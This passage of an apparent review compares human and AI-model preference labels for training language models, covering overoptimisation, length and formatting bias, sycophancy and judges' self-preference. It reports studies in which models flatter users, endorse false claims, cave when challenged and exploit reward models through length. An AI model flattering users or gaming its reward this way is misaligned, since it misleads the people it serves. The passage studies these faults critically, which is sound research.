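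With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. This is overoptimisation, in which the proxy keeps improving while the quality it stands for declines. The noisy simulated pool gave a similar curve, but with the single GPT-4 prompt the win rate never fell. GPT-4 also rated choosing the best of 1,024 answers much higher than PPO, whereas people judging the versions trained on human labels put PPO ahead, by 55% to 51%.

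Dubois and colleagues think the difference comes from consistency. GPT-4 gave nearly the same label every time, which makes its preferences easy for a reward model to learn. They found that a single label differed from the majority of other labels from the same source at a rate of 0.10 for GPT-4, 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the noisy pool. In a follow-up, randomly reversing 25% of GPT-4's labels produced a downturn, while the pool of 13 labellers without reversals showed none. Label noise therefore looks like the main cause, at least when simulated labellers do the judging.

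The rise in GPT-4's ratings is weak evidence that it was safe to continue training. GPT-4 also supplied the training labels, so its ratings could reveal whether the reward model had diverged from GPT-4's preferences, but not whether those preferences differed from people's. People rated only one policy trained on GPT-4's labels, taken from step 30, which isn't enough to tell how their ratings would have changed with further training.

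Timing also mattered in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), a study of simulated movement. The policy controlled a two-legged figure that had to stand, walk or run. The synthetic labeller was a formula, not a language model, and it always chose the movement that earned more of the task's built-in reward. For the human labels, 50 people voted on each pair of clips.

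After the first round of labels, the policies trained on human votes were ahead on all three tasks. On walking, they earned 87% of the reward earned by a policy trained directly on the formula, compared with 69% for those trained on synthetic labels. After the tenth and last round, the policies trained on synthetic labels were ahead, averaging 91% compared with 80% for human labels. The gap was much wider on standing, at 96% compared with 61%.

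Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to give useful guidance once the movements are close to what the task requires. People agreed with each other more in the later rounds, so their agreement did not show that their labels were helping. However, the same formula produced the synthetic labels and measured success, which favours those labels, and nobody asked people which finished policy moved better. The study is therefore better evidence about when human labels help than about whether language models make good teachers.

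### Mixing labels and comparing them at equal cost

Developers might want to use both kinds of label, because a teacher's labels are cheap and human labels are closer to what developers want. Lee and colleagues fitted one reward model to human and teacher labels together. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 74% for human labels alone. The researchers suggested that other arrangements might work better, such as training on the teacher's labels first and collecting human labels afterwards.

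*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) compared the results of spending the same amount on human and synthetic preference data. It priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one or two cents. With three small open models, synthetic data delivered most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at a budget of $13,000, and never overtook it on summaries. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources didn't help. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, mixed data gave win rates of 52% to 56%, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

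A model made these judgments instead of people. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task. On summaries, they agreed with the model 78% and 66% of the time, and with each other only 60% of the time. The synthetic data also differed in its prompts and answers as well as its labels. Each policy first imitated the preferred answers, so some of the synthetic data's advantage may come from better examples to copy, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

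Mixing may fail because it treats every label as equally useful. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead learned a weight for each training example. They estimated how increasing an example's weight would change the reward model's performance on a small, trusted set of preferences, then adjusted the weights accordingly. With these weights, a mixture of human votes and labels from Gemini 3 Flash produced better reward models than either source alone. Lee and colleagues' odd result with the two prompts is a reason not to assume that people would also prefer policies trained with these reward models.

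### Why similar win rates don't show similar preferences

A win rate is an average over prompts and raters, so different patterns of preference can produce the same average. Suppose people compare two policies on 50 requests for advice and 50 factual questions. If the policies are practically identical, each will win about 50 times. Each will also win 50 times if people always prefer the first policy's advice and the second policy's factual answers, or if half the raters always choose one policy and half always choose the other. In these last two cases, training on the two kinds of label has produced quite different policies.

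Two policies can have the same win rate against a shared opponent for different reasons. One could beat the starting model 70% of the time by making fewer mistakes, and the other by sounding friendlier.

The two kinds of label may have led to different faults in Lee and colleagues' summaries. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details. The one trained on the teacher's labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small could easily miss an occasional fault.

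The training method also made a tie more likely, because both policies started from the same model and the KL penalty kept them close to it. The researchers chose the final version of each policy using a model's judgments and their own reading of about a dozen examples, so a model's preferences also helped select the policy trained on human labels.

Finally, people can only judge answers by what they notice. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a user asked who made Berlin. The starting model replied that the German people did. The model trained on simulated labels described tribes arriving around 2300 BC and Romans renaming the city "Berlinium", while the model trained on human labels said Otto von Bismarck had been its mayor. Both trained models gave longer and more impressive answers than the starting model, but both made things up. The researchers could not tell whether either kind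 of training made the model more accurate, even where it won more votes.

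## Do model labellers favour length more than people do?

In the Berlin example, both kinds of training made the answers longer but no more accurate. Longer answers are often better, though, because they cover more of the question, so a labeller that usually picks the longer answer may just be picking the more complete one. Length bias is a preference for extra length that doesn't improve the answer, and people have it too. On average, model labellers seem to choose longer answers a few percentage points more often than people do, but the gap varies widely between models, and some favour length less than people do.

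### Padding and truncation

Two tests help to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In the first, researchers pad a good answer with words that add no content, and the labeller should prefer the original or call the pair a tie. In the second, they cut off part of a complete answer, and the labeller should prefer the full version. A labeller that only counted words would fail the first test but pass the second, so passing the second alone is weak evidence that a labeller values completeness.

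In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran both tests on five judges, all now old models. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded answers to 50 questions from an average of 64 words to 178. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 answers from an average of 485 words to 182, always at the end of a sentence.

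| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Preferred complete answer to truncated one (plain prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

Three judges favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter ones. But Claude's score reflects a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, and it turned positive when the prompt asked for reasoning first. The judges that favoured padding were probably not choosing on length alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.40 means it chose the longer answer in at most 70% of the padding pairs, compared with all of the truncation pairs.

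In 16 of the padding test's 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so a judge that chose the longer answer chose the original. No people judged the pairs, so the test can't show whether padding would have impressed them less.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models judge padded answers. GPT-4o made answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions wordier, then rewrote the wordy versions plainly, so that both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people voted on each pair. The models preferred the wordy version 60.1% of the time. Length was one of the two features on which the general-purpose models used as judges differed most from the human majority.

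Padding an answer without adding content is hard, though. In the paper's example, a ten-word answer about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, and the additions include a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. A labeller who preferred the longer version may have wanted those details.

Some reward models are biased towards concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. One, based on the older DeBERTa model, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. One of these four was right 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was wordy.

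### Comparing the choices of models and people

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, apparently made the first direct comparison with human labels. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 pairs of conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful assistant. People tended to favour the longer answers. The models usually agreed when people had chosen the longer answer, but agreed much less when people had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measured bias as the difference between the rates of disagreement in these two cases, which was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

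This measure can show bias even when a model chooses the longer answer as often as people do. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs. If a model disagrees with them on 12 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40, it also chooses the longer answer 60 times, but its error rates are 20% and 30%, which gives a bias of 0.10. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are probably too large for this effect to explain fully, unless people chose the longer answer much more than 60% of the time.

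Counting the disagreements in each direction avoids the problem. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, did this for questions that need detailed answers, using human preferences that came largely from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs of answers, choosing the longer answer in 248 and the shorter one in 171. The difference of 77 is about 6% of the roughly 1,370 pairs tested.

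The most recent comparison, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), covers several languages and found that judges favoured longer answers by an average of 4.7 points more than people did. When people saw no overall difference in quality and called a tie, judges that picked a winner chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *AudioJudge* (2025) found the same tendency on tied spoken answers in every model it tested.

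People can favour length strongly too. In Hindi, *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators preferred the longer answer for relevance in 85.6% of cases.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) also studied spoken answers in *MTalk-Bench*. They measured length bias as the percentage of choices for the longer answer minus the percentage for the shorter. They reported 17.3 points for a model and 12.9 for people, and concluded that model judges are more biased. But 17.3 was the highest of three models' scores. GPT-4o Realtime scored 14.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 4.1. The measure also makes the gap look larger than it is, since the most biased model chose the longer answer 58.6% of the time and people 56.5%, with overlapping margins of error.

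| Source | Model | Preference for longer answers, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | +6 points |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5 |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | +2 |
| *PRIMEAPE* | GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Phi-4-mini | −2.0 |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen-Omni-Turbo | +2.1 |
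| Du and colleagues | GPT-4o Realtime | +0.6 |
| Du and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.5 |

None of these is a current frontier model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is suspiciously low, because with 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, even if length had no effect on the verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.001, although it was among the most biased judges in both *PRIMEAPE* and Soumik's padding test. Something in the calculation may have cancelled out the effect, so it remains unclear whether newer models are less biased.

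The bias may also be small on some tasks. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about code, compared scores from models and people. Answer length explained only about 3% of the variation in the difference between the two scores.

Other studies report how often judges choose the longer answer but give no human figure for comparison. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four model judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Length clearly mattered to these judges, but people might have made similar choices.

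A low figure is just as hard to interpret. In *REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025), the judges chose the longer of two Russian answers in only 34% to 52% of cases, but they could also rate both answers good or both bad.

### How training compounds the bias

A gap of a few points between labellers can matter a great deal once a policy trains on the labels. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, and a teacher chooses it 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the longer answer scores 0.20 points higher with human labels and 0.41 points higher with the teacher's. In Lee and colleagues' training objective, where β is 0.05, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of writing the longer answer instead of the shorter one by

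- (0.55 / 0.45)^(0.95 / 0.05), or about 45, with human labels
- (0.60 / 0.40)^(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2,200, with the teacher's labels

Real training moves towards this optimum but stops well short of it. Human labels cause the same problem, but less severely.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers in the three settings they studied. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the fine-tuned starting models. They mainly blamed the reward models, which had picked up length biases from the preference data. One of the three datasets consisted of human comparisons, so using human labels is not enough to prevent length bias.

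Bharadwaj and colleagues' more recent results also suggest that reward models exaggerate patterns in their training data. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a surface feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, averaged across length and four other features.

### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators can correct a win rate for length after the judging is done. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to do this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline's. They fit a logistic model to the judge's choices:

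P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(θ + φx + instruction term)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, x is the scaled difference in length, and φ is how strongly the choices depend on that difference. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting x to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

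For a simplified example, drop the instruction term and let x be +1 when the model's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. Suppose the model's answer is longer on 80 prompts, of which it wins 60, and shorter on 20, of which it wins 8. Its raw win rate is 68%. The log-odds of winning are ln(60/20) = 1.10 when its answer is longer and ln(8/12) = −0.41 when it is shorter, so

θ + φ = 1.10 and θ − φ = −0.41

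This gives θ = 0.35 and φ = 0.75. With x at zero, the win rate is sigmoid(0.35), or 59%, so half of the model's 18-point lead over an even split came from length.

In Dubois and colleagues' tests, one model's raw win rate was 23% when told to be concise and 64% when told to be verbose. Controlling for length narrowed that gap to 42% versus 52%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena votes come from people and were not corrected for length, so the model judge had probably been giving length more weight than Arena voters did.

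The correction changes the win rate but does not change any labels used in training. To compare a teacher with people, researchers could fit the same model to both sets of choices and compare the values of φ. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for length, one of their 29 properties.

### Some length is wanted

One objection to length control is that if longer answers win because they contain more information, setting x to zero also discards an advantage that readers care about. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that attributed the higher win rates of longer answers mainly to the extra information in them. Saito and colleagues accept that length is a legitimate consideration, so they compared models with people instead of expecting a model to ignore length.

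This objection justifies rewarding information, but people seem to want information without padding. In Jahan and colleagues' regression, human preferences rose with both completeness and conciseness. Du and colleagues found that very short spoken answers did badly, but that extra length beyond a minimum often added little. The objection also doesn't explain why model judges choose the longer answer so often when people see a tie, unless the judges notice useful content that people missed.

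### Formatting

Formatting raises a similar question, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to read or just make it look more thorough. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, two people (one of them Soumik) chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The judges' preference for markdown was generally strongest for technical questions, where structure may help most, and weakest for creative writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but the reward models among them did so about as often as people did. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the structured answer in 65.5%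 of the pairs where only one answer had lists or similar formatting.

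## Who rewards flattery more, people or model labellers?

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can change what an answer tells the user, and not just how it looks, as padding and headings do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and models judge the same answers, the general-purpose models chose a flattering tone far more often than people did. A common explanation for sycophancy is that people enjoy agreement and vote for it, which teaches models to flatter them. But model labellers can favour flattery too, so a teacher's labels are not necessarily safer.

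### When agreement is a fault

Sycophancy is better defined as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim that calls for correction. A good assistant should still agree with a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader around this definition. A model first classifies each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer shows inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Strongly challenging a valid claim is a separate fault, inappropriate pushback.

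Inappropriate agreement can be subtle. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. Replying that the science is "complex and still debated" treats a settled question as open, even though it doesn't endorse the claim.

Counting all agreement can make an honest labeller look like a flatterer. Suppose two labellers each compare 100 pairs of answers. In every pair, one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees, and the user is right in 80 of them. The first labeller always picks the accurate answer, so picks agreement 80 times. The second picks agreement in 70 of the 80 pairs where the user is right and in 10 of the 20 where the user is wrong, which gives the same total despite endorsing half of the false claims.

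### How human labels got the blame

The view that human labels teach flattery comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants trained partly on human feedback. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

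To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a regression like the one Li and colleagues later used to predict which answer the workers chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of being chosen, and truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. No single feature changed those chances by more than about six percentage points.

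The regression controlled for truthfulness, so the result suggests that workers rewarded agreement more than its accuracy would explain. It doesn't show that they did so when the user was wrong, because the effect is an average over all kinds of claims.

A second experiment did test false beliefs. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote two kinds of answer to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated more plausible.

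This test was hard for the workers, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scored of 4,096 attempts and they could not look anything up. They were also judging someone else's belief, so their mistakes show that people can fall for a convincing falsehood, but not that people enjoy being told they are right.

The effect of training on sycophancy was mixed as well. When the researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, accepting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake both became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating users' mistakes and giving biased feedback on their arguments became more common. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began. The experiment can't isolate the effect of human labels, because the reward model was trained on human labels for helpfulness and model labels for harmlessness.

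### Preference data when the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the preference data with a grader that considers whether the user is right. They graded 41,783 interactions from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

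Each gap below is the percentage of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage where it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that these results weaken the claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right, and Community Alignment shows hardly any preference. But the Chatbot Arena figure is large for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement could do real harm, such as when a user plans fake reviews to get back at a landlord.

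In the study, when only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, people leaned towards that flattering answer in two of the three datasets. HH-RLHF workers chose it about 58% of the time and Chatbot Arena users about 55%, while Community Alignment's annotators were evenly split. Across all pairs, preferred answers showed inappropriate agreement more often than rejected ones by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment, partly because the two answers did not differ on this point in 80% to 87% of pairs.

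The true lean could be stronger than these percentages show, because random grading errors would pull them towards 50%. The three grader models agreed only moderately on which answers were at fault, with kappas between 0.39 and 0.52, but all three found that preferred answers were more agreeable on average in every dataset.

People also disliked unwarranted correction. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers wrongly challenged a valid claim, users rejected that answer about 74% of the time. Those votes are sensible, but a policy trained on many of them could learn to avoid challenging users at all.

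*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for flattery in personal advice, reports a narrower version of the same finding. It compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation.

### Does it matter who wrote the question?

The three datasets may differ because of whether labellers wrote the prompts themselves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt, because they are more likely to share its mistaken belief. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote their own prompts, and the dataset has by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims. But its questions and answers also differ from those in the other two, so this is only weak evidence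 for the conjecture. A proper test would have both the users who wrote the prompts and outsiders label the same pairs of answers.

The same paper shows which labels matter. If a user has a false belief, a reward model learns to favour agreement from pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Under Bradley–Terry, its average preference for agreement has the same sign as

average of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

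over those pairs. This is not the same as asking which kind of answer usually wins. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction. A few decisive votes against flattery can outweigh many mild votes for it.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The reward models therefore usually gave corrections the higher score, but training on those scores could still reinforce agreement with the user's mistake on many prompts.

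The paper presents its analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or from models, which might avoid annotators' biases. That depends on whether the rules and models have biases of their own.

### What people reward in conversation

Preference datasets mostly record quick choices between answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also measured how validation affected the people who received it, in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong, then saw an AI response that either affirmed the narrator or did not. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

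| Effect of the sycophantic model | Hypothetical conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If ratings like these became training labels, they would reward the model that left people more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise. Immediate votes may therefore be a poor guide to what participants would prefer on reflection. Excessive sycophancy has already led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o, in April 2025.

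The second experiment is more realistic but harder to interpret. Nobody could establish who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of the validation may have been deserved. Each participant also saw only one kind of model, so the study doesn't show which kind they would have preferred if they had seen both.

Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one that withheld validation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also included a baseline, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. They compared it with versions instructed to prioritise accuracy (objective), criticise only gently (soft-sycophantic), or put agreement ahead of accuracy (hard-sycophantic). They tested how often each version gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of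 the versions, then rated it out of five.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Findings from people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest for satisfaction and trust |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | Similar to no special instructions |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | Similar to no special instructions |

People were less satisfied with the objective version, which was the most accurate, than with ordinary GPT-5.4-mini (average ratings of 3.76 and 4.41). But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views at least 72% of the time on three benchmarks. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference.

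It also does not show what people disliked about the objective version. The instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and the policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day week, had no correct answers. Naveed and Fain say that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. A warmer but equally accurate assistant might have done better.

### How a teacher's rubric can reward validation

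None of this shows that a teacher would do better. A model that writes the grading rubric can build in a preference for agreement that nobody asked for, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed in a training experiment. They started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, drawn from real conversations with an AI assistant, and chose 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers.

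Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics still rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a suppressed rubric that rewarded its opposite, usually accuracy or honest criticism.

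The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them from 1 to 5 with one of the rubrics. The training method, GRPO, compares each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn even a small lead into a large advantage. If seven answers score 3 and the eighth scores 4, the eighth gets practically the same advantage as if it had scored 5. A rubric that slightly favors validation can therefore change the policy as much as one that strongly favors it, provided the answers are otherwise equally good.

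After 1,000 steps, policies trained with the emphasised rubrics showed inappropriate agreement in 39.88% of their answers on average, compared with 36.93% for the suppressed rubrics and 37.89% for a neutral one. The emphasised rubric led to more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed one for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at about six points. The average gap between the two grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and almost 3 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

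Three points is modest given how differently the paired rubrics treat agreement. A typical value would probably produce a smaller increase, because the researchers chose these values to show the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising a value sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it, as "clinical precision" did.

The experiment used one 3B policy, and a model also graded the results. The test messages contained no valid claims, so a policy could improve its score by challenging users more often, even if it had not learned to tell true claims from false ones. The experiment is good evidence that a rubric can introduce flattery, but not that teachers' rubrics usually do. The researchers did not train a policy on human labels for comparison.

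### People and models on the same answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to comparing the labellers directly. They generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, including one suggesting that modern art is lazy. GPT-4o then wrote plain and flattering versions of an answer to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. A majority of three people chose it about 50% of the time.

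Some of that gap may come from the scoring. People could call a tie, which counted as not choosing the flattering answer, while the models' verdicts had only two possible outcomes. Ties would need to be very common to explain the whole gap, though.

Four reward models, unlike the general-purpose judges, favoured flattery about as often as people did, or slightly less. But they often preferred different answers from people, disagreeing with the human majority on about 41% of pairs.

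The study tested preference for flattering language more than willingness to endorse falsehoods. In the paper's example, the flattering answer tells a user who asked about exercise that they are "absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful, which is irritating but endorses nothing false. The judges are also models from 2025, and newer ones may reward flattery less.

The answers that models and people write offer some further clues. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models told the author they were not at fault in 51% of cases. But people do not always flatter less, because flattery takes several forms. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored crowd-written answers to open-ended requests for advice and found that 19% validated the user emotionally, while 63% accepted the user's framing.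 Naveed and Fain report that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, validated the user emotionally in 78% of answers and accepted the user's framing in 50%, on a broader mix of prompts and with the same model as judge.

Current models also vary widely in how much they defer to users' views. *Pander Score* (2026) measured how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts towards the view implied by the user's message. In ordinary conversation, the leading models ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, so a developer's choice of teacher could matter as much as the choice between models and people. But the score measures how models write answers, not how they grade them, and a model that doesn't shift towards the user's view may still reward flattery in answers it grades.

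On present evidence, some model labellers reward a flattering tone more than people do. Rewarding agreement with false claims matters more, but it is unclear whether people or model labellers do this more. Sharma and colleagues showed misconceptions to both people and a reward model, and for the hardest ones the reward model preferred the agreeing answer to a helpful correction 45% of the time. But that reward model had learned partly from human labels, so it can't be treated as an independent teacher.

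No study seems to have asked people and current model labellers to judge the same pairs of answers, where one answer endorses a user's false claim and the other corrects it. The evidence on personal conflicts has a similar gap, because people rated validation highly when the conflict was their own, whereas a model labeller is always an outsider. The fair comparison would be with human outsiders such as Reddit's readers, who were quite willing to tell strangers that they were in the wrong.

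No one appears to have trained otherwise identical policies on human and teacher labels and compared how often each wrongly agrees with users. The test messages would need to include some in which the user is right, because otherwise a policy that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score.

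## Do model labellers favour answers from their own model family?

Human and model labellers can both reward length and flattery, but only model labellers can favour answers from related models. Self-preference is a bias towards answers the labeller wrote. Family preference is a bias towards answers from models in the same family, as when one Qwen model favours another's answers. Preference leakage, a term from Li, Sun and colleagues' *Preference Leakage* (2025), is a bias towards a policy that learned from the labeller's outputs, even if the policy belongs to a different family.

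Judges from most of the families that researchers have tested do favour their relatives, but by much less than early measurements suggested.

### High scores can be deserved

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by comparing a judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three unrelated models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. The unrelated models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen was not favouring itself. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have made Qwen look biased.

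Questions with known correct answers allow a stricter test. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was for answers that were better. Harmful bias persisted mainly on questions the judge itself had answered badly.

Even when a judge votes for its own wrong answer, it may not be favouring itself. A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell which answer is right, and a judge that guesses will pick its own half the time. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, judges voted for these substitutes often enough to account for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

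The remaining tenth varies between models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers, which leaves 19 points of apparent bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of voting for its own wrong answers was 35.5%, and the same control left 0.3 points.

The control also changes which models appear most biased. Chen and colleagues found the most bias in the smallest models, with a 42-point gap for Qwen2.5-0.5B and a 2-point gap for the 14B version. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same kind of data and found an excess of 9 points for the 14B model but none for the 0.5B model, which was apparently just a poor judge.

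### Four families judging one another

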